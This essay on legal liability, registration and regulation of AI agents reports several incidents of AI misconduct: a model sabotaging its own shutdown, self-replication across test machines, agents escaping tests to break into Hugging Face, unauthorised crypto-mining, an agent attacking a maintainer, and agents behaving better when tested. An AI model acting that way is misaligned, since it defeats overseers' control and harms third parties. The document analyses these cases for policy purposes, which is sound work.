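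There is good evidence that agents adapt to obstacles, but less evidence that their goals are stable. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. It may equally show that a few words in the prompt can change a model's aims, which would make the model a poor target for incentives. An agent might also recognize a legal penalty and ignore it, as Mythos 5 ignored harm that it could identify when asked.

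Agents need computing power, but they don't need to own it. Alibaba's ROME took processors to mine cryptocurrency. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a freely available model copied itself to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Penalties may also come too late. A court may take an A-corp's money two years after the harm, when an agent whose only goal was to book tonight's class has long since finished.

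An A-corp may also be judgment-proof. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they had put into the A-corp, partly to encourage people to use one. Suppose a user with $50,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, for which the user would be strictly liable. The expected harm is $1,000, but the user can pay at most $50,000, so the expected payment is $500. If the user moves the agent into an A-corp holding $200, the expected payment falls to $2. Courts can sometimes make owners pay if the owners gave the company too little money, and owners would remain liable for their own carelessness. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would protect third parties more reliably.

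The proposal is also harder to apply to harm outside contracts. An act legally counts as an A-corp's only if the agent presents the A-corp's certificate. This works for a purchase, because the seller can insist on seeing the certificate, but an agent breaking into a server has no reason to show one. To cover such harm, the law would also have to hold A-corps responsible when the agent shows no certificate, and victims would need some other way to trace the act to the A-corp.

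Competition eliminates the A-corps that lose money, which are not necessarily the ones that do the most harm. An A-corp that takes the faster route 100 times gains $6,000 and expects to pay $1,400 in legal costs, so it ends up $4,600 ahead of a rival that avoids that route. If it had to pay for the full $100 of harm each time, it would end up $4,000 behind. A-corps might therefore respond to liability much as their inventors hope and still harm strangers whenever the law undercharges for the harm.

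### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, including that they treat software as though it had desires and fears. They reply to this one that their argument depends only on how agents behave. This reply is fair, but it makes the evidence on whether agents behave stably more important.

Another objection is that an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and that letting it build up property would help it gain that power. They answer that a court can see and seize property held in an A-corp, and that an agent with a lawful way to gain resources has less reason to rebel. They also expect other A-corps to help stop a rogue one, since A-corps profit from an orderly market. Such help would be less likely if all A-corps ran on the same few models and shared the same flaws.

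The remaining objection is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They assume people will keep political control, but do not explain how voters would stop very rich A-corps from influencing politics.

They also promise to deal with criminals who switch identities and with harm so large that it happens only once, but their replies cover neither. Both would be serious problems for A-corps, because an owner could abandon one A-corp after a profitable break-in and start another, and the threat of future losses would do little to deter an agent that needs to succeed only once.

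### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some businesses would insist on dealing only with registered agents, since they would want somebody to sue if a deal went wrong. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this pressure would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and couldn't have checked its registration first. Some agents will lie about who they are. Some buyers and sellers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity. Others would rather not check, because checking costs money and might lose them a sale.

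One proposal would require agents to register and businesses to check their registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and an unregistered agent would lose access to banks and payment systems. A narrower version would cover only fields such as finance and health care. Shared liability would help third parties most, because they could also sue the business, which is usually easier to find than the agent's owner.

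Blycha and colleagues propose a different system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), modelled on the rule that companies, road vehicles and ships on international voyages must register before they can operate. Whoever creates an agent would register it, and the entry would record their identity and the authority they gave the agent. A copy would get its own entry and could never have more authority than the agent that made it. Organisations would refuse to deal with any agent without a valid entry.

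Under AULA, the agent remains property rather than becoming a company, and a person or an existing company is responsible for it. Software attached to the agent compares each proposed action with machine-readable contracts and rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. AULA is meant to stop many harmful acts before they happen, whereas an A-corp would pay after its agents caused harm.

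These checks protect the parties to a contract better than they protect outsiders. If a user's instructions and a restaurant's terms both allow an agent to hold spare tables, AULA will allow it too, and other diners still won't be able to book those tables. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary law of negligence would mostly govern compensation for strangers. They call the relationship between that law and their contracts the most significant legal question they leave open. So AULA could help a victim find someone to sue, but it doesn't set the amount that person owes.

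The system is also unproven. A supercomputer simulation is comparing the harm agents do with and without it, but there are no results yet. The company Nooriam developed and currently maintains the protocols, so it could benefit if governments adopted them. Blycha and colleagues argue, though, that the register itself should be independent of every company that builds or runs agents.

The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a register with three tiers. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier records the agent's purpose, its access to data and who is responsible for it, in return for some legal protection. Full registration adds a bond and a procedure for settling disputes. The bond would address one of the main criticisms of A-corps, because some money would be available even if the owner had disappeared.

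### Three agents and a register

A consumer's shopping agent is the easiest case because the shop can see that a real person is responsible for the order, and perhaps how much the agent may spend. Registration could also make small losses worth collecting. If one provider supplied 1,500 of the 2,000 agents that each cost a website five cents, and the law made providers liable for their customers' agents, the site could send that provider a single $75 bill.

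However, the register may name someone who was not at fault. If an entry named only Alice, it would lead the cloud company to a person who had taken sensible precautions. The register should therefore also list the agent's seller and developer.

A register cannot identify someone who runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on a home computer and never registers it. It can only make the agent less useful, because banks, shops and cloud companies will refuse to deal with it. That would stop the agent from buying a concert ticket but not from breaking into the ticket seller's computers, and an agent able to break in might also steal a registered agent's credentials. Blycha and colleagues accept that a determined person could operate outside their system, and expect it to prevent more harm as more agents join. A no-fault fund would help people harmed by unregistered agents more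 than a register would.

A developer's test agent that escapes is a different case, because a wealthy company is behind it but the victim doesn't know which one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials and would be very unlikely to have presented an ID, and a register of commercial agents would not have listed them. AULA would have listed them, since it registers agents at creation. Under Hadfield's separate proposal to register the most powerful models, the government would at least have known that the models existed. But neither proposal would have shown Hugging Face whose agents were in its database.

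The agents might have been identified sooner if OpenAI had kept a live list of every agent it was running and what each could reach. Hugging Face could then have sent details of the attack to all the registered developers and asked them to check their own lists. This is practical because there are few leading developers, but it relies on the one responsible to answer honestly.

### Cost, privacy and forged credentials

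The cost depends heavily on what has to be registered. If each copy of an agent needed its own $1 entry, and an assistant made seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, the fees for the assistant and its copies would total $18. It would be far cheaper to register the owner or the A-corp once and let the agent issue free permissions to its copies.

Checking every transaction would be wasteful too. Suppose a check costs ten cents and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the loss of the whole payment. On average, it saves a tenth of a cent on a $10 purchase and $1 on a $10,000 transfer. The check saves more than it costs only on payments above $1,000, which supports Chan and colleagues' suggestion to begin with large transactions.

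Chan and colleagues warn that websites could use a permanent ID to follow people around the internet, as they already do with cookies, and that governments could demand the names behind the IDs. Arbel and colleagues would let businesses see only the A-corp's credential, as a shop sees a valid credit card while the bank knows the customer. Investigators could get the owner's name through a legal process. But a public register of owners would weaken this protection, because anyone could search it. A private register that gave each website a different ID for the same agent would protect users better. Websites would then find it harder to warn one another about a dangerous agent, so they would have to report it to the register.

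Forged and stolen credentials could be worse than none, because they point to the wrong person. Suppose a million agents carry genuine credentials and thieves control 1,000 of them. If one in ten of the thieves' agents breaks into something, and one in 10,000 of the others does, each group commits about 100 break-ins. Although thieves control only one credential in 1,000, about half of the traced break-ins lead to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

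Registration can also keep out small competitors. A $50,000 safety audit costs half a cent per customer for a provider with ten million customers, but $50 per customer for one with 1,000. The expense might completely shut out people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues certificates verifying websites' identities. A similar service could provide simple IDs for agents, but it could not pay for audits.

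### Bills and standards in 2026

No national digital identity scheme in force covers AI agents, according to Blycha and colleagues. Estonia is testing ID codes for them. In October 2026 Vietnam's National Assembly received a draft law that would give software an electronic identity that could be linked to its owner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started work on identity and authorization for agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to enter them in a database before selling them, but the database probably leaves out most agents and does not record what a system does afterwards.

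In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that the bill would make organisations keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent running on their systems. A similar list might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner.

A more ambitious bill, the AI AGENT Act, concerns consumers' agents. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) released a discussion draft on 29 June, and by July the bill was numbered S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep a registry of approved agents. CyberScoop reports that independent bodies certified by the FTC would vet the companies that supply the agents, and that suppliers would have to link each agent to the identity of the person operating it. DLA Piper (2026) adds that users would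 give agents limited permissions, which users could cancel immediately, and that the system would create auditable records of what agents did.

In return, registered agents would gain a right to use the largest online platforms, those with more than 50 million customers or subscribers a month. Amazon can currently refuse any agent. Under the bill, it would have to admit registered agents that its customers had chosen, but it would know that someone was accountable for each one. This seems a reasonable exchange for routine shopping, and it would give companies that sell agents a reason to register.

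Third parties would gain much less, because the Office of Senator Mark Warner says that agents would have to protect users' data and act in the user's best interest, and an agent could do both while harming everyone else. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* also reports the criticism that nobody yet knows how to prove an agent acted in even its own user's interest. It adds that a Supreme Court decision this year upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A president who disliked an AI company could therefore pressure the commissioners who decide whether its agents stay on the registry.

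## Rules that apply before harm occurs

Courts award damages after an agent has hurt someone, but governments can also set rules that apply beforehand. They could require registration, make developers test their agents, make users pay for each request an agent sends, or require agents to refuse illegal acts. Because these rules cost money even when nothing would have gone wrong, and the people writing them may misjudge the risk, they are worth having only where they do something that lawsuits cannot.

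### Choosing between lawsuits and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared the two methods on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. The answers differ between a consumer's agent that books restaurant tables and an agent that a leading developer is testing.

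Liability works well when private parties understand the risk better than the authorities do. A restaurant knows how many of its cancelled tables stay empty, and a diner knows what a last-minute choice is worth. A national regulator knows neither and would probably write a poor rule about bookings. A leading AI developer also knows more about its agents than any regulator does, which seems to favour liability, but even the developer may know too little. OpenAI, for example, did not realize at first that its own agents were inside Hugging Face. In such cases, a rule that makes developers test and report can help by producing knowledge, and a regulator can write one without knowing how to build a safe agent.

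Most users could pay for a stranger's $50 dinner, and OpenAI could easily pay Hugging Face's clean-up bill. But many users could not pay for a break-in like the one Alice's agent committed, and no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. The risk that users or developers can't pay for the harm is therefore a strong reason to regulate the most capable agents, but a weak reason to regulate restaurant bookings.

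Liability also depends on victims noticing the harm and finding out who caused it, as Shavell points out in later work. A diner who can't get a table will never learn whose agent held one, and would have no claim anyway. That favours a rule about the booking itself, such as a deposit. Hugging Face's losses were large enough to sue over, and only a few companies could have been behind the attack. But Services Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had kept quiet. Requiring developers to disclose harm is especially useful because it makes later lawsuits possible.

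Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check everyone, including careful people. Suppose ten million people use booking agents, which cause an average of $2 of harm to strangers per user each year. Inspecting every user at $10 each would cost $100 million and prevent at most $20 million of harm. Software that collects a deposit automatically would be far cheaper. Now suppose ten developers each cause an expected $50 million of harm a year, and a $5 million inspection programme at each would halve that harm. Inspecting all ten would cost $50 million and prevent $250 million of harm.

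Governments can also combine regulation with liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither is always better and that using both is generally best. A regulator usually cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them. For example, it might require every developer to meet a basic containment standard but leave extra monitoring, which costs $3 million, optional. The monitoring would prevent $2 million of harm at one developer and $12 million at another. If half of all claims succeed, it would save the first developer $1 million in damages and the second $6 million. Only the second would buy it, which is the right result because the monitoring prevents more harm than it costs only at that developer. The regulator can get this result without knowing how much harm each developer could cause.

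Advance rules can also keep court errors from deterring useful projects. Suppose a safe project would earn its developer $10 million and bring other people $30 million. If there is a 20% chance that a court will wrongly hold the developer liable for a $60 million loss, the developer expects to pay $12 million, so it cancels the project. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that governments assess firms' risks in advance and set safety standards. Firms that comply would face smaller penalties or, in some situations, no tort liability. As with immunity for audited developers, victims would bear the loss if the standard were too weak.

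### Liability and the incentive not to look

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers, but argues that no form of liability is enough by itself:

1. Testing can produce evidence that a model causes harm.
2. Victims can use this evidence to prove causation, and to show that the developer knew of the danger, which may bring punitive damages.
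3. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to test less and disclose less.
4. Society relies on developers to discover these risks, because they hold most of the expertise and information.
5. Liability alone can therefore slow the discovery of the risks it is supposed to reduce.

Suppose a developer's agents cause $20 million of harm a year, and victims can prove the connection in 10% of cases, so the developer pays $2 million. A $1 million study would show how to halve the harm, but its findings would also let victims prove the connection in half of the remaining cases. The developer would then pay $5 million in damages plus $1 million for the study. The study would leave society $9 million better off but the developer $4 million worse off, so the developer would skip it.

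The same incentive affects how a company releases a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs, which may help victims of a cyberattack show which model the attacker used. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, that evidence becomes harder to find. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because the developer's main concern would be whether anyone can prove causation. Under negligence, a court might at least find the riskier release careless.

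The best reply is that courts and legislatures can make it more expensive for developers to stay ignorant of a risk than to study it. Under negligence, a developer can offer its testing as proof of reasonable care. If the court accepts this, the developer in the example owes nothing for the remaining harm, and the $1 million study saves it $2 million in damages. But the same records show that the developer knew about the remaining risk and released the agent anyway. The study pays for itself only if the developer is at least 80% sure that courts will accept its testing as proof of reasonable care.

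Lawsuits can also uncover information a company would rather not publish. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that injured people's lawyers have helped bring about car recalls. He also considers letting courts award extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. In the example, quadrupling the damages for a developer that skipped the study would raise what it pays from $2 million to $8 million, more than the $6 million it would pay after doing the study. But extra damages work worst when harm is hardest to prove without the study, because the multiplier must then be larger. If victims could prove their case only 1% of the time without it, the multiplier would have to exceed 30.

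Nobody has measured how much this incentive affects AI developers. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents and published what it found, despite the legal risk. But OpenAI reportedly acknowledged to California's investigators far more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly. That gap is consistent with Ramakrishnan's worry, although companies have many other reasons to keep failures quiet.

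Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a desperate company more dangerous. A developer with $50 billion that expects to lose an $80 billion lawsuit has nothing left to protect, so it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. In 2024 he had said such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities had begun to appear.

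California and New York already require leading developers to adopt safety protocols against some conduct that would be a serious crime if a person committed it. But California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Most of the harm that agents have done to third parties so far falls far below those thresholds.

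### Fees, deposits and limits on use

A charge on use can deter small, frequent harms that lawsuits cannot. A website could collect a fee for each automated request, or a government could tax each request. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) compares such charges with damages. People pay a charge even if no victim would sue them, but the charge is usually too simple to reflect how much harm each person does.

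Suppose a well-built agent costs a website one cent a visit because it downloads only what it needs, while a clumsy one costs nine cents. If the two are equally common, a flat fee of five cents matches the average harm. But it keeps out a well-built agent whose visit is worth three cents to its user, and admits a clumsy one whose visit is worth six. It also gives nobody a reason to improve a clumsy agent. A fee based on the amount of data downloaded, which the site can measure, would be better.

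In Shavell's model, it is best to keep full liability and use the charge only for harm that damages don't cover. If an agent causes an average of $5 of harm per job and one claim in five succeeds, the user expects to pay $1 in damages, so the charge should be $4. If the charge stayed at $4 for every agent, users would not buy a $2 safeguard that cut the harm from $5 to $1, because it would save them only 80 cents in expected damages. They would buy it if the charge for agents with the safeguard were below $2.80. A charge of 80 cents would equal the harm that damages still didn't cover.

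Shavell expects charges to work best for harms like air pollution, where each unit does similar damage and victims can seldom prove its source. He expects liability to work better for accidents such as crane collapses, where the danger varies widely. Automated requests to a website are more like pollution, but break-ins are more like crane collapses, so a flat tax on every agent to cover break-ins would mostly charge people whose agents never break into anything.

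Whoever sets a deposit or fee will tend to count only their own losses. A restaurant that loses an average of $4 when a user holds a spare table might ask for a $4 deposit. A user who gains $10 by holding two spare tables would forfeit $8 and still be $2 better off, while other diners couldn't get a table. A booking platform has more reason to set the right deposit, because it loses business whenever a diner can't find a table anywhere in town. With websites, the risk is often that the owner charges too much. Amazon could set a high fee to keep out a rival's shopping agent, so a competition authority might need to compare the fee with the site's actual costs.

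Errors in these charges show up quickly. If a deposit is too low, late cancellations continue and tables stay empty. If it is too high, people stop booking early and the restaurant fills no more seats than before. A platform could try different deposits on different nights and keep the one that works best. If a website charges agents too much, useful ones stop visiting or pose as ordinary browsers. But a mistake in a rule against rare disasters may go unnoticed until a disaster happens.

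A limit is safer than a fee when harm rises sharply past a threshold. If a server copes with 1,000 requests a minute but crashes at 1,200, a fee that is slightly too low could let through enough requests to crash it, while a cap of 1,000 would protect it. Limits could also help volunteer software maintainers, who have no easy way to charge for their time. A site that hosts their projects could allow each new account only a few open bug reports until a maintainer accepts one. The site would have to check whether the limit reduced good reports as well as bad ones, and whether agents opened extra accounts to get around it.

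### Agents that refuse to break the law

Fees and deposits change what the user pays, while O'Keefe and colleagues propose changing the agent itself. Their "law-following AI" would serve its principal loyally but refuse to do anything illegal, even when told to. An "AI henchman", loyal to its principal but not to the law, would still avoid wrongs that victims could easily detect and trace. If the faster route in the running example were illegal, a henchman would take it because the user's $60 gain exceeds the expected legal cost of $14. A law-following agent would refuse even if nobody could ever trace the user.

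Current models can read laws and reason about them, so the proposal does not require programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Developers have already taken steps toward agents that follow the law. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, for example, barred the company's models from illegal activity.

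One difficulty is that software usually cannot break the law at present. The Ninth Circuit held that only a person can violate the main American hacking statute, so an agent's own break-in would not violate it. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality.

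O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to put central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law ahead of more specialised rules, not to obey literally every law. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest when those agents exercise government power, partly because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They are unsure when the law should impose this requirement elsewhere, so a consumer's shopping agent might not be covered. More than forty scholars discussed this open question at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects their ideas without claiming a consensus.

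In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, a critic argued that an agent that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of an agent that considers everyone's preferences, but one that considers only its user's preferences has no such reason to respect a stranger's server. Someone replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among agents that ignored it.

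An agent that had to follow tort law would have to weigh its user's gain against a stranger's loss, as courts do when they judge whether someone took reasonable care. But it would still be free to cause harms that tort law doesn't cover, such as purely financial loss where nobody has a duty to avoid causing it.

It is harder to decide what an agent should refuse to do when the law is unclear. While the courts were deciding whether Perplexity's agents could shop on Amazon, an agent that refused everything possibly illegal would have given up shopping there for months. But an agent that refused only what was certainly illegal could exploit every unsettled question. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk, but leave the amount to future research. A sensible limit would depend on what a third party could lose. A 10% chance of breaking the law might be acceptable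 when an agent is buying paper towels, but should be enough to stop it from opening a stranger's medical records.

Training an agent to obey may be the hardest part. Mythos 5 kept attacking a maintainer in a replay even after researchers told it that he was a real, unrelated person. O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in a high-stakes setting, but an agent may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

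Courts could use the same standard after harm occurs. Ramakrishnan, who helped write the law-following proposal, suggests letting juries find a developer negligent without further proof of carelessness when its agent does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to financial losses from such conduct. These changes would remove two of the main obstacles facing the victims of Alice's agent.

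### Lawful harm and developers' own rules

An agent that follows the law could still hold three restaurant tables or send a volunteer a useless bug report. Protection against such lawful harm depends partly on how developers tell their models to treat people who are not their principals.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model Claude to act as a highly ethical professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it would affect. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

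In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness is the foundation. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. Those instructions usually come from the user, so outsiders probably depend most on harm minimization and on the boundaries.

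Both approaches can cover harm that no statute forbids, but they are too general to specify how an agent should weigh a user's $10 gain against other diners' $50 loss. Competition also limits what one developer can do. If its agent refused to hold spare tables, some users would switch to an agent that held them, whereas a deposit would apply to every agent equally.

Written principles do not guarantee that a model will follow them either. Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer came six months after Anthropic published its constitution. Third parties have no contract that would let them enforce these documents, and developers can rewrite them at any time.

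Ramakrishnan argues that courts could rely on developers' voluntary safety commitments in finding that they owe the public a duty of care. The American and British governments obtained these commitments partly to protect potential victims, and may have regulated less because of them. Recognising this duty would stretch existing law, and would be easier to justify for a promise made to a government than for instructions written to a model.
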